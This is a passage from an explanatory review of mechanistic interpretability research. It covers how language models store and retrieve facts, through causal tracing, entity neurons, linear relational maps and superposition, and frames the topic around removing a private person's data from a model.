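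1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save every hidden state. The probability of the right answer, here "Seattle", averaged 27%.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The rest of the prompt stays intact. The average probability of the right answer fell to about 8.5%.
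3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again but put back a single hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

They repeat the third run, the restored run, for every token and layer. The effect of a hidden state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. This effect could usually be no larger than the gap in probability between the clean and corrupted runs, which averaged 18.6 percentage points.

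Restoring a state at the end of the prompt in the last layers brought the answer back, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there. But restoring just one hidden state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, also recovered 8.7 points on average, or nearly half of the gap. So by the middle of the network, this one vector contains much of the information the model needs from the name.

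To see which component put it there, Meng and colleagues restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. Both figures come from restoring about ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring any single layer's output made almost no difference. The evidence therefore pointed to a range of layers that each add a little, rather than to one layer.

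In a further test, Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring a hidden state in the lowest layers then no longer helped the model recall the fact, but restoring one higher up still did. Freezing attention produced no such change. This suggests that the lower layers identify the Space Needle, and the middle feed-forward layers use that to produce information from which the model can get "Seattle". After that, the model no longer seems to need those layers for this fact. The researchers took this as support for the idea that the middle feed-forward layers store facts, and tested it by rewriting facts there with an editing method called ROME.

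Individual facts vary a good deal around these averages. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". For the maker of Windows Media Player, it was "Windows". *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which compared tracing with editing, traced 652 facts in the 28-layer GPT-J and found many whose effect peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editing methods usually target. Niu and colleagues also report that many facts lack the clear split between early feed-forward layers and late attention.

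A deeper problem for personal data is that causal tracing shows that an answer depends on the name, but not why. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, about where Madame de Montesson died, the token that mattered most was "Madame", so the model may have been guessing from a French title. If a model guessed "Delft" from Vinkelaar's surname, noise would destroy the guess and restoring a hidden state would bring it back, so the trace could look just like that of a stored fact.

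### Do other models show the same pattern?

Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, although attention in the first few layers mattered more there than in GPT-2. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the result to four models that generate text by filling in masked words. These models also have an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the feed-forward layers, and a late site at the answer, mainly in attention.

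The random noise used in this method may produce hidden states that never occur with ordinary text. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) avoids this by swapping in another subject, so that a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport becomes one about Pelé's. Mamba is not a transformer and has no attention, but the component that carries information from earlier to later parts of the text had a large effect only at the late site, much like attention in GPT models.

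The most serious challenge to a general pattern comes from *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* by Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025). They tested 17 models, each on 100 facts it could complete. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early feed-forward outputs had a larger effect than restoring early attention outputs. In Alibaba's Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and in several of them it had the larger effect.

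They then took the layers with the most concentrated effects and held their outputs in the corrupted state while restoring the hidden state. The figures below show how much of the restoring effect this removed.

| Model | Attention cut off | Feed-forward cut off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

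By this test, feed-forward layers matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates the role of attention, because information can get around a blocked attention layer. They instead set the outputs of five layers at a time to zero. In the Qwen models, doing this to early attention layers sharply reduced the number of subject-related words the researchers could read from the model. They conclude that these models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention.

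The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. At the last token of a name, early attention also brings in information from the earlier tokens. A model that receives "nea" without "Piet", "ro" and "Men" cannot tell that the text is about Pietro Mennea, wherever it stores facts about him. Blocking early attention would therefore damage recall even if attention stored no facts. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a map made on GPT-2 holds for every model. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) also reports that removing feed-forward layers affects factual answers more than removing attention does.

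### From the name to the answer

Causal tracing shows which hidden states matter, but gives only a rough idea of how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues traced this path in their 2023 paper on factual recall, using about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly. They describe three stages, illustrated here with the prompt "Beats Music is owned by".

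In **subject enrichment**, the early and middle layers add information about Beats Music to the hidden state at the name's last token. To measure this, the researchers multiplied the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, took the 50 top-scoring tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

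Very little of this is present at the start. In GPT-2, the average of the subject's initial token vectors gave a share of 4.1%. To find the source of the rest, Geva and colleagues zeroed the feed-forward or attention outputs of ten consecutive layers at the subject's last token. Zeroing the early feed-forward outputs cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This is among the clearest evidence that feed-forward layers supply information about a subject.

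The measure is loose, though, because it counts related words rather than correct facts. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Some of what the model adds to a name is general association with a region or profession.

The last token, "by", also needs to receive the relation, which specifies the fact to recall about the company. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the words outside the subject, over nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, the probability of the answer fell by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, but this effect peaked in later layers. The last position thus seems to receive the relation before the subject information, even when the prompt mentions the subject first.

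**Extraction.** In the upper layers, attention takes the right attribute from the enriched subject and adds it to the last position. The researchers looked for layers where the top token of attention's output was already the model's final answer. They found at least one such layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward outputs at the same position. Blocking attention to the subject cut the figure for attention to 30.2%.

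Attention does more than copy the most prominent word. The answers it extracted, such as "Apple", ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's hidden state favoured. Extraction also depends on enrichment. Giving attention the subject's hidden state from before enrichment cut successful extractions by up to half.

Attention layers may also store facts themselves. In 30.2% of successful extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) whose weights link one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network, and some heads held hundreds of them. The calculation is approximate because it uses the tokens' initial vectors instead of the hidden states that the heads receive. Still, the finding is a problem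 for anyone who plans to delete a fact by changing only the feed-forward layers.

The three-stage account has held up fairly well as an outline. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) describes such studies as converging on the view that much of what a model recalls is already attached to the subject before the model processes the relation. That would help explain why simple linear maps can read some facts from the subject's hidden state. Newer work has complicated the outline in two ways.

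*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines facts that change over time, such as who holds an office in a given year. It identifies two routes in four open models. In one, the year changes the hidden state at the subject's last token, and attention then reads the answer from there. In the other, information about the year goes directly to the prompt's last position, where the feed-forward layers use it to favour the right answer. The models use both routes for most questions, and the effects add up. So for these facts, the feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt perform part of the recall that the three-stage account assigns to the subject's position.

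The second complication is that enrichment needs only some of the layers, and not always the same ones. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They passed Merkel's hidden states through only a few chosen layers. In the layers between, they inserted states from a run about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed the skipped layers.

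For most facts, the name needed no further processing after the early-to-middle layers, as the earlier studies would predict. But recall took several layers, often with gaps between them, and most facts had at least one alternative set of layers that also worked. These alternatives were longer and reached deeper into the network. In any experiment that switches off part of a model, performance may therefore drop only slightly even if that part is important, because the model can use another path. A large drop also doesn't prove that no other part could do the same job.

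### Entity cells: one neuron for one person?

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a single neuron controlling what a model says about a person, which is surprising if recall depends on many layers. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. By analogy, the paper uses "entity cell" for a neuron that responds to one entity, such as a person or place, regardless of which fact about it the prompt concerns. A knowledge neuron, by contrast, is supposed to correspond to a single fact.

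They chose 200 popular entities: 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 others, many of them films. For each one they ran short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the memory coefficient of every neuron at the last token of the name. They standardised each coefficient against its usual level on 399 unrelated prompts, then ranked the neurons by

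score = (mean coefficient)² / (standard deviation of the coefficient)

The top neuron responds strongly to the name, and about equally whatever the prompt asks. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six (numbered 0–5) for 99% of the entities, even though nothing in the ranking favours early layers.

The researchers usually found the same neuron when they misspelled Barack Obama's name. They also found one neuron for both "FBI" and the agency's full name, and one for "Paris" in several scripts. This suggests that each neuron responds to the entity and not just to a particular string of tokens. After Alibaba trained the model further to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same neuron.

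**Suppression.** Yona and colleagues multiplied each neuron's coefficient by progressively lower numbers, down to −3. Suppressing Obama's neuron lowered the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, suppression substantially reduced recall for the matching entity without breaking the model generally.

A multiplier of −3 is a harsher test than switching the neuron off, because the neuron then subtracts three times what it would normally add and pushes the hidden state away from Obama. The result shows that the neuron has a strong and selective influence, but it is weaker evidence that the model would fail without the neuron.

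**Injection.** In the second test, the researchers checked whether the neuron could bring facts back when the name was missing. They replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the hidden state at X to an average over many entities. They then turned on the neuron for the entity the question was about, such as Obama. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

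The 131 entities that had passed the suppression test had 262 questions between them. The comparison used the 109 questions that the model answered correctly when given the name. Turning on the matching neuron recovered 63.3% of those answers, while the average hidden state alone and turning on another entity's neuron each recovered 1.8%. Using the top five neurons instead of one barely helped, raising the number of entities that passed from 41 to 42.

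The difference between 63.3% and 1.8% is too large to dismiss, but the 63.3% is probably somewhat too high, because Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity and reported the best. The strongest setting moved the neuron's coefficient 200 times as far from the average as the entity's name normally would. They acknowledge that a single fixed strength would be a stricter test, and that using only two prompts per entity may make some results unstable.

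The effect is also much weaker in other model families, where the researchers applied the same two tests to the same 200 entities.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even Qwen3-8B, a newer model in the same family, gave weaker results, with 42 entities passing both tests. In OLMo, suppressing one entity's neuron also damaged recall of facts about the control entity. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training data may be responsible, but they did not test either explanation.

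The results are even more limited for people. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 26 of the 48 entries under "people" passed the suppression test. Thor passed, but George Washington, Mark Twain and Elizabeth II did not. All 200 entities are famous, so the results are not direct evidence about someone who appears on two obscure web pages. A neuron dedicated to Vinkelaar is also unlikely, because Qwen2.5-7B has about 114,000 neurons in its first six layers, far fewer than the number of people whose names occur on the web.

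Some of the famous entities in the published list also share a neuron: Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. A neuron that seems specific to one entity may respond to part of a name or to a group of related things.

### An access point is not a store

Suppose a model did have a neuron for Vinkelaar. Its key would respond to her name, and its value would add to the hidden state a direction that marks the text as being about her. Neurons in later layers would respond to that direction and add "Delft", her school and anything else the model had learned about her. The first neuron would give access to the association with Delft, which would be stored in the weights of the later layers.

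Yona and colleagues interpret entity cells as access points to facts that are distributed over other parts of the network. The injection test supports this interpretation, because one neuron helps with different questions about the same entity, and all the later layers can still process what it adds. Geva and colleagues' finding that enrichment continues through the early and middle layers also fits. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody traced individual facts from an entity cell to the weights that hold them.

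In an idealised example from Beckmann, a single feed-forward layer does both jobs. Its first matrix combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a signal for the player, and its second matrix uses that signal to add "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls". One could change the link to basketball without changing the link to Chicago. Blocking the signal for Jordan would make both facts unavailable without changing either link.

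If Vinkelaar wanted only her birthplace removed, suppressing an access point would be too broad, because the model would lose its route from her name to everything else it had learned about her. The birthplace might also still be recoverable. The injection experiment recovered facts from prompts that contained only "X", so a model can recall facts about an entity without its name in the prompt. If the later weights still linked Vinkelaar to Delft, another prompt that produced a similar hidden state, such as a detailed description of her, might retrieve her birthplace.

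## Can a fact be read from the model's internal state with a linear map?

By the middle layers, the hidden state at the last token of a name contains much of what a model needs to answer questions about that person. The remaining layers use attention and non-linear functions to turn this vector into a prediction. For some relations, one matrix and one constant vector can replace all of that later computation and give the same answer. The matrix depends on the relation but not on the person. For example, the matrix for "plays the instrument" turns the hidden state for Miles Davis into "trumpet" and the hidden state for Cat Stevens into "guitar".

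*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) calls such a map a linear relational embedding (LRE), a name taken from older work by Paccanaro and Hinton.

### How to build the map

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" after an early or middle layer. Let o be the hidden state at the last token of the prompt after the final layer, from which the model computes its prediction. Everything the model does in between is a function F that turns s into o. An LRE replaces F with

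o ≈ βWs + b

where W is a matrix, b is a vector and β is a single number.

W comes from the Jacobian of F, which is a grid of slopes. The entry in row j and column k gives the rate at which the j-th number in o changes when the k-th number in s changes slightly and the others stay fixed. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so its Jacobian has almost 17 million entries. Close to one subject s₁, the Jacobian J₁ gives a good approximation, as a tangent does for a curve:

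F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁)

If F is nearly linear for this relation, its slopes should be similar for every subject, and an average over a few subjects should work for the rest. Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight:

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

The method needs no training because the slopes come directly from the model. For each of the eight subjects, the researchers began the prompt with the other seven facts so that the model would give the right kind of answer.

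With β = 1, the formula is the average of the eight approximations. This average understates how much the output changes from one subject to another, by a factor of between 2.5 and 4.3 in the four relations for which Hernandez and colleagues report the factor. They link the problem to layer normalisation, a step that rescales hidden states. Because of this rescaling, the map can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. For GPT-J they set β to 2.25.

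Rohweder and colleagues show why this matters by splitting the prediction into two parts. (In their version, β also scales the Jᵢsᵢ term in b.)

prediction = average output for the example subjects + β × (a term specific to the new subject)

If β is too small, the average outweighs the term for the individual, and the map gives nearly everyone the same answer. Suppose the average output scores Paris 2 points above Delft, and the term for Vermeer scores Delft 1.5 points above Paris. With β = 1, the map's output is "Paris". With β = 2, the Vermeer term doubles to 3 points, so the output is "Delft" by a margin of 1.

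### How often does the map agree with the model?

Faithfulness is the share of cases in which the LRE and the full model have the same top token. Hernandez and colleagues measured it on more than 10,000 examples covering 47 relations. The relations were 26 factual, 8 common-sense (e.g. the colour of a fruit), 6 linguistic (the past tense of a verb) and 7 about bias (the gender associated with an occupation). They used GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, and tested the LRE only where the full model's answer was right.

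In GPT-J, 48% of the relations had a map that agreed with the model for most subjects. The share was lower for factual relations, with only seven of 26 having a map that agreed for more than 60% of subjects. Many of the highest scores were for grammar and biases.

A map can also agree with the model some of the time without using the subject. With β = 0, the map returns the same vector for every subject, and it still agreed with GPT-J 17% of the time on average, compared with 43% for β = 1 and 59% for β = 2.25. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, found similar results in four newer models of seven to eight billion weights, although they fitted their maps by regression. Average faithfulness over 28 relations was 53–56%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 20%.

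Hernandez and colleagues also applied the method to the subject's initial token vector, before any layer processed it. Faithfulness was much lower, so the map depends on subject enrichment. For the sport a person plays, the map worked on hidden states from layers 7 to 17 and then failed abruptly. The researchers suggest that later layers replace facts about the subject with information about the next word. When they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came directly after the name, the map kept improving in the later layers.

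### Changing an answer by running the map backwards

A linear tool may find information that the model never uses. To rule this out, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map and used it to change the model's answers. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final hidden state o′ from the prompt about Cat Stevens and calculated the change needed at Davis's name:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

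W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only W's strongest directions, because a full inverse would amplify the weakest ones and add noise. The researchers added Δs to one layer's hidden state at the end of Davis's name, then let the model continue as usual.

In GPT-J, the new answer became the top prediction in 81% of cases on average. For the plotted relations, this success rate was close to that of replacing Davis's hidden state with Stevens's. After one such edit, GPT-J continued "Siri was created by" with "Google" and went on to mention Google Maps. These results are good evidence that the model uses the directions the map identifies. For almost every relation, the edits succeeded more often than the map's predictions matched the model's, so even a map that predicts the model's answers poorly can be used to change them.

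The edit lasts for only one run and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Why do some relations work and others fail?

The table gives results for nine relations. The GPT-J figures are from Hernandez and colleagues. The last column is from Rohweder and colleagues, who repeated the faithfulness test on OLMo-3-7B, a newer model with public training data.

| Relation | Different answers in the dataset | GPT-J: faithfulness | GPT-J: successful edits | OLMo-3-7B: faithfulness |
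|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name → typical birthplace | 8 | 92% | 96% | 97% |
| Country → capital | 24 | 88% | 99% | 87.5% |
| Person → sport | 5 | 76% | 94% | 95% |
| Person → native language | 30 | 65% | 87% | 92% |
| Person → university | 69 | 64% | 91% | 59% |
| Person → occupation | 31 | 49% | 66% | 71% |
| Person → mother | 962 | 14% | 39% | 7% |
| Person → father | 968 | 7% | 28% | 7.5% |
| Company → CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% | 5% |

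The OLMo figure for capitals is based on fewer than ten test items. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored, so these percentages are probably a little too high. The difference between the results for capitals and parents is far too large for this to explain.

The relations at the bottom have a different answer for nearly every subject. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the range of possible names may be too large for the model to encode linearly in one layer. GPT-J still gave the right first token for about 206 of the 991 fathers in the dataset. The map reproduced only 7% of those answers, so the model must reach most of them in a way that the map does not capture.

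In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same stretch of training text. They used the OLMo models with one and seven billion weights, at eight points during training, and the finished GPT-J. They scored each relation by how often edits with the inverted map succeeded rather than by faithfulness, which can be high simply because a half-trained model keeps repeating one word.

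The average number of times a relation's subject and object co-occurred had a correlation of 0.82 with that score, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Edits worked more than 90% of the time on average once pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo model. It made no difference whether a relation reached this level early or late in training.

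Star names and their constellations, which co-occurred only about 21 times on average, are an exception. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84% of the time, but only 44% of edits succeeded. So a model can learn rarely mentioned facts without a good linear map for them.

Teodora Vinkelaar and Delft appear together in two documents, far below any of these thresholds. But the thresholds are averages over a whole relation. A birthplace map might work well because the training data often mentions where famous people were born, and anyone could then apply that map to Vinkelaar's hidden state. These results do not show whether the map would return "Delft".

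Merullo and colleagues also tried to use a model's linear maps to predict how often a term had appeared in its training data. For objects, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth about 70% of the time. For subject–object pairs, it was barely better than guessing the average. Vinkelaar therefore couldn't reliably use the method to find out whether the training data had linked her to Delft.

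A map for one relation often works for another. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained maps for 79 relations and tested each one on the subjects of all the others in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. Three maps, for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait, were interchangeable. Each scored around 65% on the others' subjects for "faithfulness", which here means agreement with the true answer, not with the model's. The occupation map did better on traits than the trait map. Another block of relations shared the property "country".

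Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties, such as a country or a gender, instead of specific relations. This would explain why the maps compress well. Storing the original 47 matrices takes about 788 million numbers, but a shared structure with fewer than one million gave more accurate answers. Its advantage is smaller for new subjects, at least on the larger set of 79 relations. There it scored 42%, while always giving the most common answer scored 30%.

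If Christ and colleagues are right, a map that returns "Delft" for Vinkelaar may be extracting "a place associated with this person". She might have studied there, or have a surname that is common there. The researchers also warn that isolating properties like nationality and religion could make it easier to expose sensitive information about people.

**How prominent the fact is.** Rohweder and colleagues asked whether they could predict the faithfulness of a map without using the relation at all. Their tool, the entity lens, uses the same Jacobians but takes them from the neutral prompt "[name] is known for". For an entity e with hidden state sₑ, it computes

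lens(e) = average of Jᵢ(sₑ − sᵢ)

where the sᵢ are hidden states of other entities of the same type, such as other countries. The unembedding matrix then ranks the whole vocabulary by this vector. For Russia, the researchers hoped to find words like "vodka" and "Kremlin" near the top, since these set it apart from other countries.

For each relation, they recorded how highly the lens ranked the model's own answers and compared the typical rank with the relation's faithfulness. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the correlation was 0.74, and it rose to 0.78 after they controlled for how many subjects share an answer and how common the answer words are. In this model, co-occurrence in the training data had a correlation of only 0.46 with faithfulness.

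How easily a fact can be read therefore seems to depend largely on how prominent it already is in the subject's hidden state. The model's own writing is consistent with this. When the researchers let it write freely about each subject, it mentioned an athlete's sport in 69% of cases but a person's father in 11% and mother in 10%.

The result is less robust in other models. In six of them, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. In three of those, multiplying the subject's hidden state directly by the unembedding matrix predicted faithfulness better than the lens did, though only slightly in one case. Small changes to the prompt also affected the correlation. In Qwen3 8B, adding a line break before the name raised it from 0.34 to 0.66. The maps for parents were also 30 to 38 percentage points less faithful than the lens predicted. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of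 nearly unique answers, which make the task hard even when the fact is prominent.

A further experiment separated the map's information about the relation from the information it takes from the subject. The researchers chose 22 countries, including Australia and Brazil, whose capital is not their largest city. They combined the constant from the "capital" map with the subject term from the "largest city" map. The hybrid produced the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original "capital" map, while the constant alone produced none. The constant appears to specify the kind of answer, and the subject term appears to supply information about the country that is useful for either relation.

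OLMo answered correctly for all 22 countries, but the "capital" map missed ten of them. It got 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset and only 5 of the 13 that the researchers had added, which appear less often in text. Some of its wrong answers were famous cities associated with the country, such as Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast. A map applied to an obscure Dutch person might make the same kind of mistake and return "Amsterdam".

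### First tokens and shared surnames

Some of the spread between relations comes from how researchers score the answers. They compare only the first token, because the final hidden state predicts just one. The names of the 968 fathers in the dataset begin with only 400 different tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, so a map could be marked correct for naming a different man whose name starts with the same token. Agreement on full names can only be the same or lower, so the maps may do even worse on parents than the results suggest.

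By contrast, the result for universities looks better than it should, because OLMo-3-7B's predicted first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, which would be a safe guess for anyone. Two other relations, the years of presidents' births and elections, at first had a faithfulness of 100%, but Rohweder and colleagues discovered that the map and the model were both just predicting a space. With that error left in, the correlation between the lens and faithfulness would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

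Names can also cause errors on the input side of the map. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was "whistlebl", apparently because the model associated the surname with a Norwegian law firm known for whistleblowing work. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. In both cases, the hidden state at the end of the name seems to have represented a better-known namesake. This is a serious problem for personal data because a readout for a private person may be a fact about somebody else, and in Sobel's case it concerned religion.

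Low faithfulness does not show that a fact is missing from the hidden state either. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) compared LREs with a linear probe trained to reproduce the model's answer probabilities. The LRE could not approximate the answers of Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B about whether a sentence was in the past, present or future tense, but the probe matched them closely. The probe had the advantage of training on about 8,000 sentences, and tense is a property of a sentence, not a fact about a person. Still, the result shows that an LRE can miss information that another linear method finds.

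Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to get around the first-token problem. They built the map from the average of all the answer's tokens, took the answer's hidden state from an earlier layer, and inverted the map to get a direction for each answer, such as "located in France". In Llama 2 7B, these directions identified the right answer 81% of the time, compared with 74% when they used only the first token and the final layer. The test needs at least two subjects with the same answer, one to build the direction and one to check it, so it can't be used on a father with only one child in the dataset or on a capital city.

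### Agreement with the model is not truth

A map that faithfully reproduces a model's answers also reproduces its mistakes. When Valer and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 to classify statements as subjective or objective, it did slightly worse than always choosing the more common label. Their probe still reproduced most of the model's answers from the hidden states in its middle layers.

The best-scoring relation in the table links names to birthplaces, and its map agreed with GPT-J 92% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues list this relation among the biases because it is based on what a name suggests, not on where anyone was born. Another relation in the same group links names to religions and reached 80%. A birthplace map that returned a Dutch city for Vinkelaar might therefore reflect only her surname, so here too one would need a comparison with similar names, such as those of invented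 people.

Lu and colleagues made up 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four chat models about them. Since the subjects did not exist, any specific answer was a fabrication. One model, for example, placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States. The more linear a relation was for real subjects, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining to give one, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. Lu and colleagues suspect that a shared linear structure makes it easy to produce a plausible answer for any subject.

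They did not apply the maps to the invented subjects, so this explanation remains a guess. Linear relations also tend to have fewer possible answers, which makes guessing easier, although the link held under most of their controls for this. When told to reply "I don't know" if they didn't have the answer, most of the models produced almost no fabrications.

Conversely, a true fact can be readable from the hidden state while the model gives a false answer. Hernandez and colleagues stated a falsehood twice in the prompt, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer for only 2% of 11,891 such prompts, although it could state all of these facts without the false statements in the prompt. An LRE applied to the last mention of the subject ("England") ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three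 in 71%. This is another reason not to treat a wrong answer as proof that a fact is gone.

### The map does not identify the weights

Suppose a birthplace map recovered "Delft" from Vinkelaar's hidden state, and a comparison with similar names ruled out a guess. The layers below the point of reading would have produced the hidden state, which is the only part of the calculation specific to her. The layers above that point would have determined W, which is an average over eight other people. The result would therefore not trace the fact to a particular feed-forward layer or neuron.

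The best layer for reading a fact can be an early one. For capitals in GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues took the hidden state after layer 3 of 28. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) also reports that information about an entity is available at its own token from the earliest layers, although it controls the output only after it reaches the end of the prompt. The early hidden state for France might already contain "Paris", or it might only identify France clearly, with W, which summarises the 25 layers above, supplying the capital. The map's success with countries outside the eight examples makes the first explanation more likely but does not exclude the second. If the hidden state already contains "Paris", the weights to change would be in the bottom three layers or in the initial token vectors. Otherwise, they could be almost anywhere in the network.

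## Does each fact have its own place, or are facts spread across the model?

Reading "Delft" from a hidden state does not tell us which weights put it there. To study how weights store facts, some researchers invent a set of facts and design or train a small network to store them. They then know what the network contains and can often prove how much it can hold. In some of these networks, each fact has its own neurons. In others, every weight helps store every fact, or the facts are in the vectors that represent the subjects. Experiments on real language models suggest that they store facts in a mixture of these ways.

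### A neuron for every fact

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes a feed-forward layer designed with three neurons for each pair of a subject and an answer. For Teodora Vinkelaar and Delft, one neuron would respond to her name together with "born in" and output "Delft". Another would respond to her name and "Delft" and output "born in", and the third would respond to "Delft" and "born in" and output her name. Setting all three to zero would remove her birthplace and leave other people's facts in place, but it would also remove any other fact that links her to Delft, such as having worked there.

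This design is easy to analyse but very large. For 1,000 people and 1,000 possible answers, it needs three million neurons. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) compares the one-neuron-per-fact approach with the theoretical minimum number of weights. If a hidden state has d numbers, each neuron needs a multiple of d weights. But choosing one of V possible answers takes only log₂V bits, and a weight can hold a few bits, so the minimum number of weights per fact grows with log V. With d = 4,096 and a million possible answers, d is about 200 times log₂V.

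Trained models seem to be much closer to the minimum. Dugan and colleagues cite several studies in which the number of facts a language model could store grew with its size at the best possible rate. Allen-Zhu and Li, in a later paper in their series on invented biographies, measured about two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, seven billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, or 700 million facts of 20 bits each. Qwen2.5-7B has only about 530,000 feed-forward neurons. The 700 million figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of how many facts the model stores, but even 1% of it would mean about 13 facts per neuron. Most facts therefore probably have to share neurons, although a model could still have some neurons dedicated to very common facts or, as with entity cells, to famous names.

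### How facts can share the same weights

Researchers call this kind of sharing superposition. A network represents more things than it has neurons or dimensions by using overlapping patterns. This overlap causes interference, where activating one pattern partly activates others.

The simplest example is a linear associative memory. Exact recall requires orthogonal input vectors, so a memory whose vectors have length d can hold at most d facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) shows that the memory can hold more if recall doesn't have to be exact. A language model's output can be noisy as long as the right token still gets the highest score.

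They give each of N subjects and each answer a random vector of length one, and store all N pairs in one d × d matrix by adding up their outer products. When the network looks up a subject, the right answer gets a score of about 1. Every other stored pair adds noise to that score, equal to the overlap between its subject and the one being looked up, multiplied by the overlap between its answer and the one being scored. Each overlap is typically about 1/√d, so their product is about 1/d, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. The noise from the N pairs therefore partly cancels, and its total is typically about √N/d.

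With d = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the typical noise is 100/1,000 = 0.1, which is small enough for the right answer to have the highest score. The matrix holds ten times as many facts as it could with orthogonal vectors. Nichani and colleagues prove that the capacity grows in proportion to d², the number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. They prove a similar result for a feed-forward layer with m neurons, whose capacity grows in proportion to md.

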